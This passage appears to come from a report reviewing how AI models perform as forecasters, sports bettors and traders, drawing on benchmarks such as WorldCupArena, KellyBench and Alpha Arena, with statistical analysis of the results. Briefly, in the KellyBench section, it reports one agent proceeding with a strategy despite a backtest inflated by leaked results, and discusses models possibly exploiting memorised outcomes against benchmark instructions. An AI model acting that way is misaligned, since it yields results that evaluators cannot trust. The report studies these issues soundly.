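In Prophet Arena's 2025 results, the best model and the market also nearly tied. GPT-5 had an average Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. The models had seen the market's prices, so their forecasts were not fully independent of it. Some models beat the market when an event was still far off, but prices became more accurate as the result approached. Despite GPT-5's accuracy, simple bets based on its forecasts lost money, returning about 94 cents per dollar.

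Dominus applied a stricter test to ForecastBench in August 2026, comparing 527 entries with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some of the 527 entries will look good by luck. The test was demanding because forecasters had been given a price ten days older. On a leaderboard of 273 entries, about a quarter scored better than they would have by copying that older price.

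Cassi and the superforecasters each beat the later price when tested alone. Testing them separately is reasonable because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 on their 57 questions, compared with 0.100 for the market. That is a useful improvement, but with so few questions the true advantage could be close to zero.

### The 2026 World Cup

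*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI systems on the 104 matches of the men's football World Cup. Nine received a package of team news, statistics and, where available, betting odds. The other four searched for their own evidence. All forecasts were due 24 hours before kickoff.

The share of results (win, draw or loss) that the systems predicted correctly ranged from 58.6% to 70.7%. The baselines fell within this range:

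| Forecaster | Correct results | Correct exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 with search (best system) | 70.7% | 17.2% |
| Most common prediction in a group of fans | 69.7% | 15.6% |
| BetVictor, a bookmaker | 68.3% | 16.3% |
| Polymarket | 65.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemini Deep Research (lowest on results) | 58.6% | 12.1% |

Claude's lead over BetVictor is two or three matches. With about 104 matches, a score near 66% has a standard error of almost 5 points, so this lead is weak evidence of greater skill. Wang and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive because the forecasters covered slightly different sets of matches and the odds could be more recent than the systems' forecasts.

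Even the 12-point gap between the best and worst systems may be due to luck. If 13 equally good systems made independent predictions, luck alone would typically separate the best from the worst by about 15 points. The real systems often picked the same teams, which would make the gap from luck smaller. An evaluator would need to compare their predictions match by match to estimate how much smaller. The results support the claim that leading models pick winners about as well as a bookmaker, but they are a poor basis for ranking the models.

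On a measure that gives partial credit for nearly correct scores, the best system led BetVictor by about 3 points on the original scale. The displayed values, 68.5 and 53.4, suggest a clearer advantage of 15 points because they come from an S-shaped formula that stretches differences in the middle of the scale. Reversing the formula gives about 73.8 and 70.6.

Some of the errors came from upsets that all the systems missed. All 13 predicted that Spain would beat Cape Verde by three or four goals, and the match ended 0–0. The market had put Spain's chance of winning at 89%. On whether Spain would win, a forecast of 89% would have a Brier score of 0.79, and a forecast of 99% would have a score of 0.98. Counting correct results treats these two errors as equal.

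One event can also dominate a score. In one part of the test, the systems predicted the whole tournament before it began, and naming the champion was worth 25 of the 100 points. One version of GPT-5.4 named Spain, the eventual winner, and scored 73.1. The other version named a different team and scored 47.7, although the two did about equally well on everything else.

*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a separate study with a very similar name, collected 4,494 predictions from six models. The models picked 63.9% of match results correctly, level with always picking the bookmaker's favourite, which they usually did. Taking a majority vote did not improve accuracy because the models often made the same mistakes. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026) asked four models for probabilities and found that they differed in calibration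 even when they picked the same results. Scoring probabilities therefore reveals differences that counting correct picks misses, but even thousands of predictions cover only 104 matches.

### Are forecasters near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of geopolitical events, such as elections, have a large irreducible error, which comes from chance in the events themselves and which no forecaster could remove. They think trained people are already close to this limit and predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform them, especially teams of them. In terms of the Brier formula, this means that *q*(1 − *q*) makes up nearly all of a good forecaster's score, leaving little avoidable error.

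The Metaculus results are consistent with this. The bot team almost closed a gap of 20 points in about a year but has not passed the Pros. A forecaster that was about to overtake them would look the same for a season or two, however. The tests also cover much more than geopolitics. Metaculus includes questions about car deliveries and petrol prices, and most of Prophet Arena's events were sports. A direct test would need a large set of geopolitical questions on which the best AI systems and teams of trained people both made forecasts.

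Some evidence suggests that AI forecasters can still improve. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, an August 2026 essay by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says that AI agents can't read some web pages and sometimes misuse probability. If agents with these faults forecast almost as well as skilled people, agents without them might do better. The author has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the faults may not affect many forecasts.

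Irreducible error is also hard to measure because it depends on what forecasters can find out. Suppose half the events in a set have a 90% chance of happening and the other half have a 50% chance. Someone who can't tell the two groups apart will say 70% for every event and average 0.21. Someone who can tell them apart will average 0.17, midway between 0.09 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so 0.21 isn't the limit even though the 70% forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A tie between people and AI could therefore mean that both are at the limit, or that both are missing the same information.

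How well an evaluator can compare forecasters is a separate matter. In the example of an event with a 70% chance, no forecaster can average less than 0.21, however many questions they answer. But more questions do make it easier to tell who is closer to 0.21. Suppose one forecaster always states the true chance, *q*, and another is always wrong by *e*, written as a fraction. The number of independent questions needed for the average difference to equal two standard errors is

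$$n = \frac{16\,q(1-q)}{e^2}$$

For events with a 70% chance, this gives:

| Second forecaster's error | Average Brier penalty | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.01 | about 340 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | about 1,300 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | about 8,400 |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | about 34,000 |

Halving the margin of error in a comparison takes four times as many questions. Two good forecasters are therefore hard to rank, even if both could still improve a lot on questions where they make the same mistakes. The Metaculus spring comparison had a margin of error of about 3.6 points with 99 shared questions. Reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions, which is a lot of work for ten human experts.

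To measure irreducible error directly, an evaluator would need to replay the same situation many times, which can be done in a game but not with an election. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test how well AI predicts the effects of particular changes. Researchers can restart a saved game repeatedly and record how often each outcome occurs to estimate *q*. They could then calculate how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable in the game, although the proportion might be very different for real elections or wars.

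## Betting on a football season: KellyBench

GPT-5's forecasts in Prophet Arena were about as accurate as the market's, yet simple bets based on them lost money. To profit from forecasts, a bettor also has to spot odds that are wrong and decide how much to stake. KellyBench, which the London start-up General Reasoning released in April 2026, tests agents on the whole process. They replay the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, the top division of English football, and try to grow their money as much as possible.

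*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) divides the season into 120 matchdays. On each one, the agent sees the fixtures and the real odds that bookmakers offered shortly before kickoff. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The agent has match results since 1993 and player statistics since 2008, and it can build statistical models on a computer without internet access. After the agent bets, the software settles the bets and supplies the day's results, which the agent can use to improve its models during the season. A run takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls and costs about $2,000 with a model like GPT-5.4.

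### The Kelly rule

The test takes its name from John Kelly, who worked out in 1956 how much a gambler should stake to make a bankroll grow as fast as possible in the long run. If a bet wins with probability *p* and pays a profit of *r* pounds for each pound staked, the gambler should stake this fraction of the bankroll:

$$f = \frac{rp - (1-p)}{r}$$

Suppose a winning bet pays £2 of profit per pound staked, and the agent thinks the bet has a 40% chance of winning. The rule gives (2 × 0.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.1, so the agent should stake 10% of its money. If the rule gives a negative number, the agent should not bet.

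These odds imply a probability of one third, because at that probability the bet breaks even on average. Whether the agent's bankroll grows depends on the true chance. The table compares the full Kelly stake with a quarter of it, over many bets of this kind:

| True chance of winning | Growth per bet, staking 10% | Growth per bet, staking 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +1.0% | +0.4% |
| 35% | −0.5% | +0.1% |
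| 30% | −1.9% | −0.3% |

In the middle row the bet is favourable, but the agent still loses money at the full stake because it has overestimated its advantage. Many professional gamblers therefore stake only a fraction of what the rule recommends, which slows growth somewhat but protects them against their own errors.

That protection limited a loss in one run of Claude Opus 4.6 on the first day of the season. The agent's model gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, while the odds implied 12.5%. The full Kelly stake would have been about £69 of the agent's £220, but the agent bet a quarter of that and lost £17.

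With fair odds, meaning odds that include no margin for the bookmaker, the average logarithmic growth of someone who follows the Kelly rule is

$$g = \sum_x p^*(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = D(p^*\,\|\,q) - D(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

Here *p*\* is the true probability of each outcome, *p* is the agent's estimate and *q* is the market's. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a set of probabilities is from the truth. Growth is positive only if the agent's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. In the example above, the market's estimate is 33.3% and the agent's is 40%, so the bankroll grows only if the true chance is above about 36.6%.

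KellyBench sets a higher standard because its odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%. A bettor who is as accurate as the market will lose about £5 of every £100 staked, so an agent has to be more accurate than the market by enough to cover the margin.

### All five models lost money

Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each. The last column gives each model's score on a measure of strategy explained later in this section.

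| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Strategy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 12.7% |

Three of the 25 runs made a profit and six lost everything. The published results cover only models available in April 2026, and newer ones may do better.

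Agents had to bet on every matchday, but a bet could be as small as a penny. An agent that bet one penny on each of the 120 matchdays could have lost at most £1.20, or about 0.5% of its money, and would have finished ahead of all five averages. Returns therefore depend on caution as well as skill. In one run, GPT-5.4 worked out that its model was slightly less accurate than the market and bet pennies on 60% of the matchdays.

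Log loss measures forecasting skill more directly. It is higher when a forecaster gave a low probability to what happened. On the bets they placed, all five models had a higher log loss than the market, by 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 and by 0.080 for Kimi K2.5. This difference is essentially the growth formula with the sign reversed and actual results in place of true probabilities. Badly sized stakes therefore don't fully explain the losses, because the models' probabilities were also worse than the market's that season.

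Some losses came mostly from mistakes that anyone can identify by reading the logs, whatever the results of the matches. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for calculating Kelly stakes but never managed to use it, and it bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton through a malformed command. In another run, it announced 39 times that the season was over while its money dwindled. In 13 of the 25 runs, the agent failed at some point to use the betting tools correctly.

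### Twenty-five runs of one season

GPT-5.4 has the best average return, but this is very weak evidence that it is better than Opus 4.6. Their averages differ by 3.3 points, while the standard error of Opus 4.6's average, based on five returns, is about 11 points. GPT-5.4's average is at least as uncertain. The difference between their returns on individual matchdays was also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.209).

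The order was reversed in the first version of the paper, which used three runs per model. *첨단 AI 모델들이 프리미어리그 경기에 베팅했더니···“모두 손실”*, a report on that version in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, gives average losses of 11% for Opus 4.6 and 13.6% for GPT-5.4. Jacobs adds in *Study finds even the best AI models lose money betting on soccer* that the only profitable run was by Gemini 3.1 Pro. If General Reasoning kept the first three runs and added two, the averages imply that the two new runs of both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were each model's best and worst, so the first three had made both models look much more consistent than they were.

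More runs would average out the model randomness and show which model did better in this season, but every run would share the same fixtures and results, and so the same world luck. Grady and colleagues warn that their significance tests may overstate the differences between models for this reason, and that a single season can't support very strong conclusions.

The season was also unusual. Matches averaged 3.28 goals, compared with a historical average of 2.67, and 82 ended in draws, compared with a typical 97. Betting on draws would probably have done badly in every run, even if it would have worked in most other years.

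A few bets can decide an agent's result for the season, even though some of the luck evens out over 380 matches. In GPT-5.4's most profitable run, the agent staked £8.64 on an unlikely outcome in Arsenal's match against Aston Villa and got back £86.40. That profit of about £78 was more than the £75 the agent made over the whole season. Every run could have made the same bet, so model randomness helped determine which runs benefited from that world luck.

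Grady and colleagues simulated 50,000 seasons to estimate how much Opus 4.6's results might vary. For each season, they picked one of the agent's five runs at random and redrew the returns from that run's matchdays. About a third of the simulated seasons ended in profit. This method allows for luck in individual matches, but it can't show how the agent would do in a year with fewer goals, because every simulated season consists of matchdays from 2023–24.

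The same problem affects comparisons with people. Someone with two years' experience of modelling football spent a week on the task and made 5.1% from only 39 bets. An AI researcher who was new to betting lost 4.3%. Grady and colleagues conclude that models systematically underperform humans. Two people and one season are weak evidence for that, especially as the researcher's result is well within the range of GPT-5.4's runs.

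The experienced modeller's own probabilities gave those 39 bets a 38% chance of losing money overall. If those probabilities were right and profits followed a bell curve, the average profit would take about 43 seasons to reach two standard errors above zero. A bettor with a real advantage could therefore bet for decades without proving it from profits alone.

### Grading the strategy

Grady and colleagues' answer to this problem is to grade how the agent bets as well as how much it wins. They consulted people who had worked at leading quantitative betting funds and drew up a rubric, or marking scheme, with 45 criteria worth 52 points. They published only four of the criteria, so that the benchmark stays useful for longer:

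| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Kelly staking | 0 for none, 1 for the full stake, 2 for a fraction of it |
| Modelling changes in team strength | 0 for none, 1 for a weighted average or Elo ratings, 2 for a state-space model, which treats strength as a hidden quantity that drifts over time |
| A special approach to newly promoted teams | 0 or 1 |
| A correction for chance findings after testing many ideas | 0 or 1 |

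Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 26.5%, while the experienced human modeller's strategy scored 73.1%. The low scores suggest that the agents left much of their data unused, and according to the logs, they mostly ignored the detailed player statistics. The gap is evidence against the objection that the agents lost simply because nobody could have won with that data in the Premier League's betting market, which is among the most efficient in the world.

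Two runs of Opus 4.6 show why decisions and outcomes need separate grades, because the agent made the more serious mistake in the more profitable run. In the run that lost money on Burnley, the agent worked out what was wrong with its model, rebuilt it to give more weight to the bookmakers' odds, and finished almost level. In the most profitable run, which gained 21.5%, the agent never adapted its strategy. When it tested that strategy on past seasons, it calculated a return of 9,858% because answers had leaked into its training data, and it went ahead anyway. It avoided large losses because its stakes were small.

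Across all runs, higher rubric scores correlated moderately with better returns. About 8% of runs that scored 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of those that scored 0 to 5. But the rubric awards points for careful staking, and an agent that never stakes more than a small fraction of its money is unlikely to go bankrupt. Grady and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helps explain why the rubric predicts bankruptcy so well. A better test would remove the staking criteria and check whether the others still predict returns.

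Differences between models also make the results harder to interpret. A more capable model may both write strategies that experts like and make fewer careless errors. If so, the score and the return would rise together even if the recommended techniques were useless. Similarly, runs that fully adapted during the season lost 11.1% on average, while runs that never adapted lost 70.0%, but most of the runs that fully adapted came from the two strongest models.

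An experiment can separate these explanations by changing the strategy while keeping the model the same. Grady and colleagues did this by showing the rubric to Opus 4.6 in three runs. Its strategy score rose to 55.0%, as expected once it could read the rubric, and its average loss shrank from 11.2% to 0.7%. Giving it more than 30 research papers on sports prediction did not improve its returns, and neither did switching to the Claude Code harness.

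The rubric experiment has a good design but far too few runs. If returns with the rubric vary as much as they did without it, the difference of 10.5 points has a standard error of about 18. An 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of that size would require about 85 runs with the rubric and 85 without, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even then, the result would apply only to the 2023–24 season.

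### Whose idea of a good decision?

The rubric reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it builds in the experts' beliefs about what works. An agent that discovered a profitable method unknown to the experts might get few points for it. Outsiders also can't check whether they agree with the criteria, since most of them are secret.

GPT-5.4's worst run is hard to interpret. The agent kept a running total for each of four betting rules and switched to whichever had earned the most. Grady and colleagues describe this as the model's most sophisticated strategy, and it lost 32.9%. The strategy may have been good but unlucky that season, or switching to recent winners may be a poor idea, because a rule that has just done well may only have been lucky. We can't tell which from one season's results, or from an expert's approval unless there is independent evidence that the expert's advice makes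 money.

Some measures of decision quality depend less on expert opinion. An evaluator can check whether an agent's bets follow from its own probabilities, or whether it bet at better odds than the closing odds, which are the last ones offered before kickoff. If an agent bets at 3.0 and the odds later fall to 2.5, the market has moved towards the agent's view, and the evaluator learns this before the match is played. The second check relies on the market being accurate, and it wouldn't work in KellyBench because agents there bet at the closing odds.

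Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing agents, used both checks on 56 agents that bet on the World Cup through Polymarket. It reports that 68% of the agents would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets according to their own probabilities. That figure still depends on the results of 103 matches. The company also found that in 24% of bets, agents went against the outcome their own reasoning most supported, and it treats this as a mistake.

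An agent can bet on the team it expects to lose without contradicting its own predictions. Suppose it gives the home team a 50% chance of winning at odds of 1.8 and the away team a 30% chance at odds of 4.0. By those estimates, a £1 bet returns 90p on average on the home team and £1.20 on the away team, so the agent should back the away team. A check for consistency therefore has to take the odds into account as well as the agent's predictions.

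### When the model remembers the results

All five models' training data extends past the end of the 2023–24 season, so they may remember the results. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City but had to rely on its statistical model instead. Vaguer memories could help too. An agent that remembered the season as high-scoring could lower its estimates for draws without saying why.

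KellyBench blocks internet access and instructs agents to follow a rule-based strategy, with the penalty of losing their whole bankroll if they don't. Grady and colleagues read the logs and saw no sign that agents had broken this instruction. They also argue that agents using their memories effectively would not have lost so much money. This is reasonable evidence against extensive cheating, but a small benefit from memory would be hard to see, because the agents might have lost even more without it.

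If memory affects the agents' results, it should help them, so it doesn't weaken the finding that none of the models made money on average. But it makes comparisons between models less certain, because some may remember more than others. If a future model profits on this season, memory will be one of the first explanations to rule out.

Research on share trading shows how large the effect can be. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training data often contains both news and later articles about the market's reaction, so a model learns the event together with its outcome. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) developed a way to suppress such memories while a model makes decisions. They tested it on five fairly small models trading shares in five very large companies. With the memories suppressed, average returns over the period covered by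 the training data fell by 67.1% in the model that changed most. Returns in 2025, after that period, changed little for the three larger models, which suggests that the method mainly removed memory and left skill intact.

Another approach is to train models only on text from before the period being tested. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares such models with versions trained on later data, using the same headlines and trading test. One model's average return rose about 17%, from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), when its training data extended past the events. That gain is much smaller than the largest effect Li and colleagues found, so the size of the problem evidently varies a lot between models and tests.

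A live season avoids the problem, as live forecasting questions do. For example, Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) reports that seven chatbot-run fantasy teams were scoring about as well as the average human manager early in the 2026–27 season. General Reasoning plans a live version of KellyBench once models start to do well on the replay. Each live season will take about nine months and add only one season to the evidence. KellyBench already includes the 2000–01, 2010–11 and 2020–21 seasons, which General Reasoning set aside for training agents. Testing on those as well would show much sooner whether a strategy works in more than one year, although the models may remember those results too.

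## Trading in financial markets: live contests and backtests

A live football season takes nine months, but a trading contest can produce winners and losers within days. In October 2025 a start-up called Nof1 started a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six AI models each traded with $10,000 of real money for 17 days without human help.

According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. Perpetual futures are contracts for betting on a price rising or falling, often with borrowed money. Every two to three minutes, each model received prices, trading volumes and the state of its account, but no news. It then decided whether to buy, sell, hold or close a position, and how much to stake and borrow.

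### Four losses and two profits

Reports of the result agree that Qwen3-Max came first, DeepSeek came second and the other four models lost money. They disagree about how much those four lost. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives each model's profit or loss, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances:

| Model | Final balance, from Protos' figures | Final balance in ForkLog |
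|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

Protos' figures are probably the right ones. They match the percentages in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* also reports that the organisers announced a 22.3% gain for Qwen and a loss of more than 62% for GPT-5.

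On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. On 31 October, DeepSeek was ahead with $14,764 to Qwen's $13,121, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. DeepSeek would have won if the contest had ended that day instead of three days later.

Qwen's profit also came from very few trades. It made 43, and Protos reports that 25% to 30% of each model's trades made money, so only about 11 to 13 of Qwen's did. While the contest was still running, Nof1 wrote that "early successes may be the result of luck", and that the ranking had changed from one trial run to another.

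A simple way to check for luck is to compare the models with a trader who has no skill. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same six coins, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. Around the peak on 27 October, random trading matched the best model's profit about 10% of the time. If that is the chance for one random trader, at least one of six independent random traders would match it about 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). The real models' results were linked because they traded the same coins, so the figure for them is probably lower. By the end, most of the gains had gone, and Ross found that no model had done better than random trading.

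Some of the losses came from fees rather than bad luck, because a trader pays fees whether the price rises or falls. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, almost a quarter of what it lost.

### Four profits in the same two weeks

Nof1 ran a second contest, season 1.5, in late 2025. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks in four parallel competitions, with $10,000 per model in each. Nof1 told the models to trade defensively in one competition, showed them their rivals' performance in another, encouraged heavy borrowing in a third, and used the fourth as a baseline. Together the models lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profits.

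Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 34.59% in the competition where models could see their rivals' performance. AIgazine reported that Grok also made a profit in the other three competitions, and Sina puts its combined return across all four at 12.11%. Grok started each competition with the same amount, so the 34.59% gain accounts for about 8.6 of those 12.11 points, most of its total profit.

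Grok made a profit in all four competitions, although only 6 of the 32 results were profits. If each result had an independent 6-in-32 chance of being a profit, the chance that at least one of the eight models would profit in all four competitions would be only about 1%. Grok's record is therefore hard to explain by model randomness alone.

World luck is a much better explanation, because all four competitions covered the same two weeks. A model that happened to favour a stock that was about to rise could profit from it in all four. If a model's four results had a correlation of 0.7, they would be worth about 1.3 independent results, according to the formula for linked forecasting questions. Nof1 could learn much more by running one competition in each of four different months.

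Grok's success may also have come from trading less. In the competition it won by the widest margin, it made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. Trading less lowers fees, which is a real advantage, but a model could do that without being good at picking stocks.

Selection is also a problem across contests, because someone who reads only about the winners would get a very misleading picture. Business Standard cites a comparison of 11 AI trading arenas by the blog Flat Circle. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made a profit in only two of them.

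### How long a good trader needs

The Sharpe ratio is a standard measure of how good a trader's returns are for the risk taken. It divides the average return, after subtracting what a safe investment would have earned, by the standard deviation of the returns:

$$S = \frac{\text{average return} - \text{safe return}}{\text{standard deviation of returns}}$$

Suppose a trader earns on average 15 percentage points a year more than a safe investment, and this margin typically varies by 15 points from year to year. The trader's Sharpe ratio, which is the average margin divided by its typical variation, is 1, which is good. Over four years, the expected gain adds up to 60 points. The typical variation grows only with the square root of time, to 30 points, so the expected gain is two standard errors above zero. In general, for a trader with a Sharpe ratio of *S*, the expected result after *T* years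 is *S*√*T* standard errors above zero.

Seventeen days is about 0.047 years, so a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would be only about 0.2 standard errors above zero at the end of Alpha Arena. The table shows how little such a short contest can reveal, assuming that returns are independent and follow a bell curve:

| True Sharpe ratio | Chance of beating a safe investment over 17 days | Time until the expected result is two standard errors above zero |
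|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Never |
| 0.5 | 54% | 16 years |
| 1 | 59% | 4 years |
| 2 | 67% | 1 year |
| 3 | 74% | About 5 months |

Even after four years, the good trader has only about a 50% chance of showing a result that strong. Reaching an 80% chance takes about eight years. A model with a four-year record at the end of Alpha Arena would have had to start trading in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

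Checking the account more often doesn't solve the problem. Alpha Arena's models made thousands of decisions, but their average return over the 17 days depends only on the starting and ending balances. More frequent data improves only the estimate of how much returns vary, which is the ratio's denominator.

The formula implies that a 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio is about 3.9 units wide after one year. Wang calculated intervals from the daily returns of 26 runs, each about a year long, and their median width was also 3.9. A trader with a measured Sharpe ratio of 1 after a year could therefore be excellent or bad.

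### Splitting a return into exposure and alpha

Researchers can learn more from the same returns by working out where they came from. A portfolio of stocks will usually rise when the whole market rises, and its market exposure, or beta, measures by how much. If the market gains 10%, we would expect a portfolio with a beta of 0.6 to gain about 6% without any skill in choosing stocks. A portfolio may also have style exposure, meaning it leans towards a type of stock, such as small companies or recent winners. Alpha is the average return left over after accounting for these exposures.

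Wang estimated them with a regression on each run's daily returns:

$$R_t = \alpha + \beta_1 M_t + \beta_2 Z_t + \beta_3 G_t + \beta_4 W_t + \varepsilon_t$$

*R* is the agent's return minus that of US Treasury bills, and *M* is the market's return minus that of Treasury bills. *Z* is the return of small companies minus that of the market, *G* is the return of growth-heavy technology stocks minus that of the market, and *W* is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. Each *β* measures how strongly the agent's return moves with *M*, *Z*, *G* or *W*, and *ε* is the part of the day's return that none of them explains.

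The 91 runs covered six models and three periods: the rising US market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The models were small to medium-sized, so the results may not hold for the strongest models. Wang split each run's return into parts and added up their sizes, ignoring whether each was a gain or a loss. In the median run, exposures made up 78% of this total. No run had a statistically significant alpha.

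For a single run, that is weak evidence that the agent has no skill. Alpha typically had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year, so only an alpha above about 14% a year would have been significant. An agent with a true alpha of 3%, which would be valuable to an investor, would need about 23 years to reach two standard errors. The average alpha over all the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. These agents as a group therefore probably had no substantial positive alpha, at least in those three periods.

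The 2022 results show why this split matters. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 index lost 18.6% that year, and all six models lost less on average. They had only 44% of their money in stocks on an average day, so their smaller losses don't show that they were good at avoiding bad stocks. The same caution held them back in 2026, when the fund gained 12.1% and no model averaged more than 8.1%.

The agents' timing did not help them either. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks when the market peaked in February 2020, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. A simple rule that bought stocks when their prices were trending upwards gained 67.4% that year, more than any agent.

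### Comparing each choice with a random one

A run has only one final return, but it contains many decisions that an evaluator can check. Wang replaced the stock in each purchase or sale with a random one from the same sector, on the same day, 1,000 times. If an agent has no skill at choosing stocks within a sector, its decisions should on average rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions. The 91 runs averaged the 54th percentile. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, while chance would put between four and five in each group. The runs were somewhat more spread out than expected, but showed no clear tendency to beat random choices.

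This comparison can reveal false signs of skill. Over the 20 trading days after a purchase, the stocks that agents bought beat the S&P 500 fund by 1.01% on average, which was statistically significant. But the stocks they sold also beat it, by 0.94%. Both groups did well because Wang's list contains 56 of today's largest companies, and companies usually become large after their shares have risen. Random choices from the same list share that advantage, so they are a fairer standard than the index.

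The 9,101 decisions provide less evidence than 9,101 independent ones would. Agents decided only every fifth trading day, which gives about 144 decision days across the three periods, and decisions on the same day share the same news and market movements. The random swaps keep an agent's sectors and the amount it invests the same, so they test only its skill at picking stocks within those sectors.

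Another method is to remove something the agent uses and see whether the agent does worse. Five of the six models tended to buy stocks with good news. Wang reran two of them without any headlines, and their returns fell by an average of 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 2.7. Giving each stock another company's headlines lowered returns by 2.2 points, again with an interval that included zero. Large benefits from the news are therefore unlikely, though these runs can't rule out a benefit of two or three points.

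### Hiding the names of the stocks

Splitting a return into exposures doesn't show whether the agent remembered the period, so Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, used the split but also hid which stocks and dates the agent was seeing. Their benchmark, KTD-FIN, covers 300 large Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026. It replaces every stock name and date with an alias, both in the instructions and in the results of the agent's tools, but leaves returns and other price patterns unchanged.

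In a test of the disguise, ten models tried to identify 200 combinations of stock and date. Even with five guesses at the stock and a margin of seven trading days on the date, no model got both right more than 1.5% of the time.

Replacing real names with aliases changed how one model explained its trades. With real names, it recommended a chip maker partly because of a jump in the share price on 18 October, an event it could not have identified from the price data it received. With aliases, it referred only to things like recent returns and volatility. Without any market data, the model still traded when it received real names, but kept its money in cash when it received aliases.

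Ten leading models then traded with the names hidden. Five of them beat the index, which gained 36.9%. These are the results for four of the ten, with the sources of their returns in percentage points:

| Agent | Total return | From the market | From style | From choosing stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
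| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The parts don't add up to the total return because they are averages over several runs, while the total comes from the median run. Choosing stocks lowered the returns of nine of the ten agents and barely raised Claude's. GPT-5.5 came second by total return but sixth by stock selection. The four agents with the worst stock selection also traded the most, as some of the losing models in Alpha Arena did.

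The exact ranking by stock selection is uncertain. The gap between Claude and Qwen is less than one point over 27 months, and it depends on which styles the researchers included. If an agent favours a profitable type of stock outside their nine styles, the method will count the gain as skill at choosing stocks. Tests in other periods and markets would be needed to find out whether Claude really selects better than Qwen.

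### Measuring what agents do

An agent's behavior is much easier to measure than its profitability. Wang added a rule to the prompt of GPT-5.6 Luna telling it to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. In all six pairs of runs with and without the rule, the agent held a smaller share of its money in stocks when it had the rule. The average difference was 30.3 points, with a 95% interval from 24.6 to 36.2, which was enough to show that the agent followed the rule. The effect on returns in the same pairs was anywhere from a loss of 19.4 points to a gain of 4.5, so six pairs were far too few to show whether the rule was profitable.

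Other rules gave similarly clear results. When Wang told the agent to always keep 30% or 50% in cash, the share of its portfolio in stocks also fell in all six pairs. In Alpha Arena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 set a target price for a Bitcoin trade and kept to its plan through 443 consecutive checks over nearly 16 hours, until the price reached the target.

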